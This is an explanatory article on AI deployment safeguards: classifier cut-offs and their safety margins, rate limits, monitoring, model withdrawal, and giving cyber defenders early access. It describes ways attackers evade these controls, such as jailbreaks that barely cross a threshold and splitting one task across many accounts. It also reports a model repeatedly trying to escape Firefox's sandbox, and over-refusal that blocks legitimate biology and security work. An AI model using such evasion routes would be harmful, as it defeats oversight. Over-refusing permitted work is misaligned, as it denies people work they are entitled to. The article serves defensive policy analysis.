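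OpenAI expected the new safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. Its monitoring for unauthorized actions by the model can also interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

### Moving the cut-off

Classifiers of this kind usually give each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. Anthropic deliberately sets its cut-off low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra range of blocked requests a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so when the margin is wide, they give the attacker nothing dangerous. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

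Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Those in the middle are "dual use", meaning that they can serve attack or defense.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors" |
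| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The developer could set the size of the margin according to its confidence. Suppose a looser cut-off would flag 2% of the 10 million sessions instead of 5%, but catch 88 attackers instead of 95. It would spare 300,000 sessions and let seven more attackers through, or about 43,000 sessions spared per additional attacker. If each fallback costs $1, loosening the cut-off is worthwhile only if an additional attacker does less than about $43,000 of damage on average.

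Now suppose the developer thinks an attacker who gets through will probably do $10,000 of damage, but sees a 10% chance that the model is dangerous enough for the damage to be $10 million. The expected damage is about $1 million, so the strict cut-off is right. If further testing of the same model makes the developer more confident and lowers the 10% to 0.1%, the expected damage falls to about $20,000 and the developer should loosen the filter. The break-even chance is about 0.33%.

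In practice, Anthropic has moved its filter in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Wide margin in cybersecurity, and most biology requests fall back | A more capable model that Anthropic wanted to release soon |
| July 1 | Tighter: a new classifier flags more harmless coding requests | Amazon's findings, which had led to the June shutdown |
| August 7 | Looser: about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Rewritten rules and a retrained classifier |
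| September 1 | Looser: about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | More precise classifiers and a change in what they should block |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for the August change, the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules that separate allowed biology requests from blocked ones, and then retrained the classifier. It also checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Because professional research stayed blocked, the 85% drop suggests that most of the biology requests Fable had been diverting were ones Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

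The 60% figure for September is harder to interpret because it reflects both a looser policy and fewer mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes it partly to a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write exploits or search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers can often obtain without the source code. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter still caught all the harmful examples.

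Anthropic has adjusted the cut-off partly in response to evidence. It tested its filters before loosening them, and it tightened them after an unfavorable report, although it thought the report showed only routine defensive work. But it loosened them mostly because it had better classifiers and new rules, not because it had grown more confident that the underlying model was safe. It found Mythos 5.1 better at hacking than Mythos 5 and cited that ability as a reason for keeping a wide margin.

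Anthropic had also announced the direction of the change in advance. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, said at the June launch that it was being "deliberately more conservative", and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time. Anthropic didn't specify in any of these announcements which test result would justify which cut-off, so outsiders can't check whether the filter moved by the right amount.

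The link between ability and filter strictness is clearer when we compare models. Claude Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in the risky fields, and its filter is looser. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back less often, and that biology and chemistry questions don't fall back at all.

### The cost of wrongly blocked work

Fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions on average, but they are spread unevenly. If biologists and security specialists account for 3% of sessions and the filter flags all of them, an overall rate of 5% means that it flags only about 2% of everyone else's sessions. Fable then gives the specialists little beyond what they would get from using Opus directly. They may also pay for blocked requests, because Anthropic charges for those about biology in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

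Outside testers found the same unevenness in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, describes two ways the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5. One let Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable refused, and the other counted refusals as failures. The two methods gave nearly the same score on Vals AI's overall index (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus's answers and 55.56% without them.

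That difference also shows how much a fallback helps. Opus answered enough of the refused questions correctly to add almost 38 percentage points, so a scientist with questions like these loses little when Opus answers instead. Performance seems to drop more on longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

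In August, Anthropic still regarded Fable 5 as unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It gives two examples to show why harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against.

Anthropic accepted these drawbacks to release the model sooner. Penn conceded at the launch that the safeguards might stop some harmless requests at first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

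Mowshowitz defends the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by arguing that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos. Without the filter, the public would have had to use the weaker model for everything, which is worse than using it 5% of the time. The argument is persuasive about the June launch, because a virologist who can't use Fable for virology still has Opus and gains Fable for other work. It is less persuasive once some laboratories have Mythos and their competitors don't.

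Users can also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). If people move to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the filter loses Anthropic customers without making anyone safer.

### Skills that carry over between fields

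The classifiers sort requests by subject, but a model's ability in one subject depends partly on general skill. Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task, yet the Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built specifically for work on proteins.

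A developer therefore can't count on making a model safe in virology by leaving that task out of its training, because a model that reasons well about biology in general may acquire the dangerous ability anyway. This is one reason to put the limit in a separate filter and to make that filter broad. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but by June it was no longer certain that this was enough.

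Filters also can't stop people with harmful aims from using Fable's general skills in programming, reading scientific figures and managing long projects, as long as their requests look ordinary. Blocking all help with these tasks would remove most of the model's value.

Anthropic bases its conclusion that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity on tests that Fable's classifiers recognized as cybersecurity. These tests are weaker evidence about tasks in which only some steps look risky. An uplift trial comparing the two models on complete tasks of that kind, with Fable's classifiers on, would provide more direct evidence.

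## Limiting how much each user can do, and keeping the power to withdraw it

A developer can also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests each customer can make, or the amount of text the model can process for them, in a given time. OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits, and two of them, fair access and managing the load on its servers, have little to do with safety. The third is protection against abuse, but OpenAI's example is someone flooding the service to disrupt it, not someone using the model to attack others.

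### What a rate limit counts

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI limits how many requests and tokens software developers can use per minute or per day, and they have to stop when they reach any one of these limits. For example, 20 short requests exhaust a limit of 20 requests per minute even if they use only a small part of the token limit. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each customer organization.

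Some developers set separate limits on input and output text. Willison reports in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that Anthropic's top standard tier at the time allowed 2 million input tokens a minute but only 400,000 output tokens.

Users who run many agents in parallel reach a usage limit sooner. In September 2026, a user on OpenAI's community forum reported that parallel workers doing a security scan had used up a fresh weekly allowance in about 44 minutes.

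Many online services enforce rate limits with a method called a token bucket, in which "token" means a permit rather than a piece of text. Suppose a bucket holds up to 1 million permits and refills at a steady 1 million a minute, and each request uses one permit per text token. If too few permits are left, the service rejects the request and the customer has to wait. A customer with a full bucket can use 1 million text tokens at once and then about 16,700 a second. The bucket's size limits the largest burst, and the refill rate limits the daily total, here to about 1.44 billion tokens.

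OpenAI also restricts sudden growth in use. Its rule of thumb is that customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute should increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, it takes about two and a half hours to go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute.

### Higher limits for customers who spend more

OpenAI raises a customer's limits automatically as the customer buys more credit. According to the software vendor Respan, a new organization on the lowest paid tier gets 1 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's flagship models, and 40 million once it has bought $500 in credit.

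Buying $500 of credit shows that a customer can pay, which is weak evidence of good intentions. The $500 isn't an extra cost to an attacker, who can spend the credit on the attack. A long record of harmless use would be better evidence, but a customer doesn't need one to buy the credit.

The limits have also loosened as models have become more capable. Willison reports that OpenAI raised the lowest paid tier's limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000. The top tier already had 40 million, but customers had to spend $1,000 to reach it. These changes suit businesses that build products on the models. If OpenAI had set the limits according to its doubts about dangerous abilities, we would expect at least some to have tightened.

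OpenAI applies the limits to organizations and projects, not to individual people. An organization may be a single hobbyist or the operator of an app with a million users, so a low limit for everyone would make many ordinary products impossible. OpenAI advises businesses to set their own limits for each user, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

### Harms that need volume

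How much a cap helps depends on how much use an attacker needs.

| Harm | How it depends on volume | What a cap can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass phishing with personalized messages | More messages reach more victims | Reduce the number of victims |
| Copying a model through its answers | The copier needs a large collection of answers | Delay the copy or make it worse |
| Scanning many systems for flaws | More scanning covers more systems | Reduce the number of systems scanned |
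| Breaking into one network | The attacker needs one successful run | Stop it only if the cap is below what the run needs |
| Getting one dangerous answer | The attacker needs a single reply | Limit the number of failed attempts |

Even for phishing, a cap has to be far lower than OpenAI's current limits to make much difference. If each message takes 500 tokens, a limit of 1 million tokens a minute allows 2,000 messages a minute, or almost 2.9 million a day. Holding an attacker to 1,000 messages a day would require a daily cap of 500,000 tokens, which a user on the lowest paid tier can use up in 30 seconds. Even then, the attacker could ask for one good template and fill in the names with ordinary software.

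When a single answer could be dangerous, capping blocked attempts is more useful than capping total use. Suppose each attempt to get around the safeguards has an independent 1% chance of working. An attacker who can make 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If the developer suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success is about 5%. But the developer would also suspend many biologists and security researchers whose harmless requests set off the filters, so it would need a quick way to restore their accounts.

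### A break-in for $168

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test that shows how little model use a single intrusion can require. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it has no planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

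GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If the whole $168 had gone on output, the model would have written 4.2 million tokens. Some of the money pays for input, which is cheaper, so the total may be much higher. Agents also resend text the model has already processed, and OpenAI charges less for this "cached" input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists cached input at $1 per million tokens for the earlier model. The table assumes that this price fell by 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra, as the standard input and output prices did, and that the limit of 1 million tokens a minute applies to it.

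| If all $168 went on | Total tokens | Tokens per minute over 15.4 hours | Runs that fit within the limit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, at $40 per million | 4.2 million | About 4,500 | About 220 |
| New input, at $8 per million | 21 million | About 23,000 | About 44 |
| Cached input, at $0.80 per million | 210 million | About 227,000 | About 4 |

A new paying customer therefore has enough capacity for several such runs at once, even in the last row. A spending cap would be a greater obstacle. With a limit of $100 a month, an attacker using one account could not pay for a median run until the second month. But a cap that low would also rule out a lot of legitimate work. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest agent users consume more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, enough for about 42 median runs.

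The $168 isn't the price of breaking into a real company with the public model, because the institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real attack could take much more work, but even 20 times as much would cost only $3,360. The main obstacles in public use are therefore the model's refusals, the classifiers and the target's defenses.

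Any fixed cap also becomes weaker as models become more efficient. The same break-in cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint tested generally available models on a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. None could find it in May, but finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. This is only one flaw, and Xint benefits from alarm about flaws because it sells tools for finding them. Still, on these figures, a developer would have had to cut its spending cap by about 90% in two months to keep the number of such discoveries per account constant.

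### Many accounts

An attacker can get around a cap by using several accounts. If a developer limits each account to $10 of use a day, an attacker needs 17 days to pay for a median run with one account, but only one day with 17 accounts. The attacker can use all the accounts for a single attack, because software on the attacker's computer can keep the notes and send each step through a different account.

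A cap therefore works only if extra accounts are hard to get. Identity checks help by tying each account to a person, although people can resell verified accounts. Developers can also look for accounts that share a payment card or seem to be working on parts of the same task. A cap makes such groups easier to find because it forces an attacker to open many accounts, any of which may lead the developer to the others.

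### Records and monitoring

The faster a developer can stop misuse, the more use it can allow. Before the developer suspends it, an account can use at most its rate limit multiplied by the time the developer takes to notice a problem. At 1 million tokens a minute, an account that goes unnoticed for a day can use 1.44 billion tokens, enough for 7 to 340 median runs under the assumptions in the table. Suspending the account within an hour would interrupt all of them, because the fastest run took more than five hours.

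Detecting misuse this quickly usually requires automatic monitoring, and investigating it requires records. Because attackers can spread a task over several conversations, OpenAI has expanded the context that its monitoring systems use for high-risk users.

Some developers make data retention a condition of access, partly because they need the records. Anthropic retains Fable data for 30 days, so it can investigate a report that arrives three weeks after an attack, but not one that arrives after six weeks. If an attack lasted 90 days, investigators would have records of only the last third.

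Some customers have good reasons to object to having their conversations stored. A hospital or law firm may have promised to keep its clients' information confidential, and stored conversations are a target for thieves. OpenAI offers "Zero Data Retention" for GPT-6 Astra to eligible API customers, who need its approval. Under such an arrangement, a developer can still screen requests as they arrive but has much less to examine afterwards, so it should know more about these customers in advance.

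More records don't automatically lead to faster action. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warns that too many alerts can overwhelm reviewers. It divides alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and alerts about real but approved activity, such as an authorized penetration test. Since most flagged sessions are harmless, a developer could respond to a first alert by lowering the account's rate limit until someone has reviewed it. An innocent customer would then have slower service instead of none, and an attacker would have less time and capacity to finish an attack.

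### The menu of corrections

*Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, covers cases in which a model turns out to be dangerous after release, because tests missed something or because people found ways to make it more capable. It groups the possible responses under five headings.

| Correction | Examples | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people, or keep only an approved list | Everything, if they are still allowed in |
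| Limit frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | The same abilities, but less use |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can consider, stop customers from training it further | The remaining abilities |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | Other uses |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or ban its return until an independent review | Nothing, unless they have a substitute |

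A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and people use them to destabilize a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more restrictions and tracking.

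In a second fictional case, partial measures are not enough. People use a leaked model to find ways around another model's filters faster than its developer can block them. The developer considers limiting access to approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so the developer withdraws its own model completely.

A developer that withdraws a model can return customers to an earlier version (a rollback), a step that software companies often automate. The earlier version must not have the same problem, the developer must have enough computers available to run it, and customers must check that their products work with it. OpenAI lets customers lock in a particular "snapshot" of a model to keep its behavior consistent, and a forced change of version would take that consistency away.

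O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each response. In their example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless one by similar methods. The company then holds an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also calls for such thresholds, along with continuous logging and monitoring.

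A filter has to block a dangerous answer automatically, because the user may copy the answer before a person can review it. For decisions that allow more time, O'Brien and colleagues suggest considering whether several people should have the authority to stop a model, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to halt production.

### What a withdrawal costs

The threat to suspend one account is credible because suspension does the developer little harm. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues point out that shutting down a whole model can break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. They expect these risks to grow as more people depend on a model and use it for more sensitive work.

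Early withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that companies would withdraw a model later. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Claude Fable 5 was also only three days old when a government order led to its 18-day suspension. Anthropic disputed the danger, so its reluctance doesn't show that it would keep a model running if it agreed the danger was serious.

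Suppose a report suggests that attackers can use a model to cause $100 million of harm a day. If shutting the model down would cost $1 million a day, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance that the report is right is above 1%. Two years later, when many businesses depend on the model and a shutdown would cost $50 million a day, the chance would have to be above 50%. By then the developer will rarely have strong enough evidence to act quickly, so a threat to shut the model down will be barely credible.

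A narrower correction can remain credible for longer. If blocking one kind of request would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $2 million a day, it would be worthwhile if the chance of the harm were above about 2%. With that block in place, a full shutdown would prevent at most another $10 million of harm a day and cost an extra $48 million a day.

Substitutes also make a shutdown more credible. If customers could move to an older model that gave them 80% of the value, the daily cost would fall from $50 million to $10 million, and the required chance from 50% to 10%. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, especially where an interruption could endanger people. They also recommend contract terms that would let the developer impose corrections with less legal risk.

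O'Brien and colleagues also suggest industry standards, regulation or financial incentives, so that a developer loses less to its rivals if it withdraws a model early. Until these exist, a developer that releases a model on weaker evidence because it can withdraw it later should at least test the fallback with real customers and publish its conditions for withdrawal.

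## Giving defenders the model first

Developers can also control when people get a model. A developer may plan to give everyone the same abilities eventually but give them to defenders first. This head start is especially useful in cybersecurity, because a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed after attackers get the model.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, called this strategy "differential access" in 2025. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches for developers: promote wide access to lower-risk abilities, manage access to medium-risk ones by favoring certain defenders, and deny higher-risk ones to everyone except a few selected defenders.

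In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall that the 2025 report proposed a small coalition of organizations, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, that would use AI to fix their own software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later did much the same. Ee and Kraprayoon stress that "differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders, so a developer has to help defenders as well as hold attackers back.

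### The precedent of vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have long given defenders a head start on individual flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers usually publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker produces one sooner.

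Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, list three conditions for defenders' early access to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the software's maker must patch it before someone else finds it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers work out what it fixed. AI makes all three harder to meet. For example, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one, and AI then helps them write an exploit faster. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write one for an already public Windows flaw.

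Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports Anthropic sends in January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Shorter deadlines make sense if other people will soon find the same flaws, but they give software maintainers less time.

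Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders a head start with the model itself. Early access delays attackers' ability to find many flaws, whereas disclosure rules keep one flaw secret.

### A race between two pipelines

*The Oracle's Gambit* treats the release as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker uses the previous one until the window ends. If W is 0, both get the new model at the same time. The developer can also withhold it from both for the full 48 weeks of the game.

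Every week, the attacker and the defender can each attempt one step on one flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

A better model raises the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. With Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given week is 26%, so that step takes an average of 1/0.26, or 3.8 weeks. The following averages add up the steps for one flaw, leaving out the attacker's second route.

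| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker finishes first when both sides have the same model, but a head start lets the defender finish first. An exploit does one unit of damage a week if no user has the patch, and less as more users install it. With these average times, the attacker does about 7.6 units of damage when both sides have Mythos Preview and about 3.1 when only the defender has it.

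The developer chooses the window that gives the highest payoff:

U(W) = u(W) − c × ℓ(W)

- u(W) is the defender's welfare: the expected damage over the 48 weeks, counted as a negative number, minus a small cost for each step the defender takes.
- ℓ(W) is the number of weeks the attacker goes without the new model, which is W for a head start, 0 for an immediate public release and 48 if nobody gets the model.
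- c is what each week of delay costs the developer, for example in lost sales. The main results use 0.05.

Landolt and colleagues find u(W) by working out the best moves for both sides, backwards from the last week. They repeat this for every possible window and compare the payoffs.

### The best window in the model

Giving both sides better models does little for the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. This is partly because the estimated chance of writing an exploit in a week rises more than sixfold, from 4% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises from 9% to 31%.

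If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. The difference in capability between the two sides therefore matters much more than the level of capability they share.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. Before subtracting the loss from delay, this improves welfare by 3.48 compared with an immediate public release. The delay reduces welfare by 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. A longer head start would add little, because 24 weeks already provides most of the benefit of keeping the attacker on the old model.

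With only one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. Whether there are one or two flaws, the best window is a little longer than the defender needs to ship the patches, which takes about 10 weeks for one flaw and 20 for two.

Landolt and colleagues also randomly varied their estimates of the models' abilities, 150 times for each step between models, with one flaw. The last column of the table adds the defender's average time to ship a patch, calculated from the paper's central estimates.

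| Step | How often a head start is best | Median best window (middle 80% of results) | Average reduction in attacks | Time to ship a patch with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks (8 to 36) | 41% | 21 weeks |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks (9 to 25) | 32% | 15 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks (2 to 15) | 14% | 13 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks (9 to 15) | 23% | 10 weeks |

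In a separate test with made-up abilities, a larger jump between models required a longer window. In the table, the windows mostly get shorter even though Mythos Preview was a large jump, probably because a defender with a better model also finishes sooner.

### What the 168 days rest on

The cost of delay is an assumption, and the higher it is, the shorter the best window. A value of 0.05 means that a week's delay costs the developer 5% of the damage one exploit does in a week when nobody has the patch. At that value, if a delay costs $100 million a week in lost sales, the exploit must do $2 billion of damage a week. The formula also assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as its own. A developer that gave them half the weight would choose the same window as one that gave them full weight but had twice the delay cost.

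The models' abilities are estimates too. Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and to estimate weekly chances of success from benchmark results. Because the same model produced all five sets of estimates, they may share its mistakes. The random variation reflects the differences between the five sets of estimates, so it would miss an error common to all of them. For example, the panel's estimate implies that turning a patch into an exploit takes an average of 3.4 weeks with Mythos Preview, which is hard to reconcile with the 31 minutes it needed for the Windows flaw. The results depend little on this number but more on the chances of writing exploits and patches, which came from the same panel.

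The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, whereas real defenders may patch the wrong flaw first because they lack this information. Landolt and colleagues accept that this overstates the defender's strength, but argue that a head start would still be the right choice because the benefit comes from the gap in ability.

They allow for at most three flaws because each additional flaw makes the calculation much larger. Anthropic had reported an average of more than seven flaws per open-source project by November. If each flaw added 12 weeks, as the second one did, seven would require 84 weeks, much longer than the game lasts. This rough extrapolation suggests that a small team with many flaws to fix could need far more than 24 weeks.

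The game also assumes that the new model never leaks during the window. At the leak rate assumed earlier for a program of 200 organizations, the chance of at least one leak in 24 weeks would be about 37%.

Finally, the analysis assumes that no other developer has an equal model, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition to future work. OpenAI released the "Mythos-like" GPT-5.6 Sol 93 days after Glasswing began, although with safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. If attackers got an equal model in week 13 of a 24-week window, the developer would lose 0.55 units over the remaining 11 weeks, and defenders would gain almost no further advantage.

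The case for some head start is therefore much stronger than the case for exactly 168 days. Landolt and colleagues also say their calculation identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

### Head starts in 2026

The real head starts look short or long depending on which abilities we count.

| Ability | Selected defenders got it | The public got it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities of a Mythos-class model | April 7 | June 9, with Fable 5 | 63 days |
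| Searching source code for flaws with a Mythos-class model | April 7 | September 1, with Fable 5.1 | 147 days |
| Writing exploits with a Mythos-class model | April 7 | Still restricted in September | At least 147 days |
| GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards | September 3 | Planned for "the coming days" | Days |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities | By early September | Still restricted in November | About two months or more |

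The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are well short of the paper's 168. But Fable 5's fallback kept Mythos's hacking skills from attackers unless they got around the safeguards, so the 147 days are a better comparison for those skills and come fairly close to the paper's figure. Safeguards can therefore extend defenders' head start beyond the public release. The game can't represent this because everyone in it gets the full model when the window ends.

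Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so defenders could not fix much with a head start of a few days on the standard version of Astra. Any useful head start has to come from Astra's restricted abilities.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and that the European Union had been offered it, but that most of the world was left out. People everywhere benefit when a popular browser is patched, but a bank in an excluded country can't use the model to check software it wrote itself.

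### What Mozilla did with early access

Mozilla had one of the clearest successes. Its Firefox 150 browser came out two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with fixes for 271 security flaws that the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. One of the bugs Mozilla later described was 20 years old.

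A high-severity flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defense. Mozilla also saw the model repeatedly try one way of escaping the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, but an earlier change to Firefox's design blocked it.

The model was only part of the reason for the success. Mozilla had already built a system that ran AI models on many files at once, tested whether each suspected flaw was real, removed duplicates and sent the rest to engineers. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could swap it in. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

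*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. The increase to 271 does not measure the difference between the models, because Mozilla had also improved its methods. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If Schneier is right, attackers could find many of the same flaws with public models, and restricting Mythos would give defenders a smaller advantage.

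A fix also doesn't protect people until they install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It made an exception in May and published 12 reports to encourage other software makers to start looking for flaws.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, have moved much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629. Although the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, the number of unpatched flaws had tripled to about 4,460. At the average pace since May, patching those would take almost four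 years, even with no new reports.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some reports are false alarms and maintainers don't intend to fix every real bug. But the count also excludes most of what the models have found. Anthropic had almost 38,000 possible flaws on its list in November, and people have to check them, which limits how quickly it can report them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

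Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. A stronger model therefore helps less if nobody has time to fix the flaws it finds.

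Delays also give other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Maintainers rated 51% of the flaws in his comparison as high or critical severity, while Claude rated 92% that way. Defenders may therefore spend part of a head start on flaws that are less serious than Claude's ratings suggest.

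VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the flaws most useful to attackers in time, so we can't tell from it whether the head start worked.

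Ee and Kraprayoon argue that early access will be wasted unless someone also decides which defenders need help first, turns the models into tools that a hospital or water utility can use, and gets those tools to them. They want governments to fund this work and to send engineers to organizations that lack them. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than restricting access. The two strategies can work together, since a head start gives defenders time to find and patch flaws, but the slow progress in open-source software supports spending more on patching.

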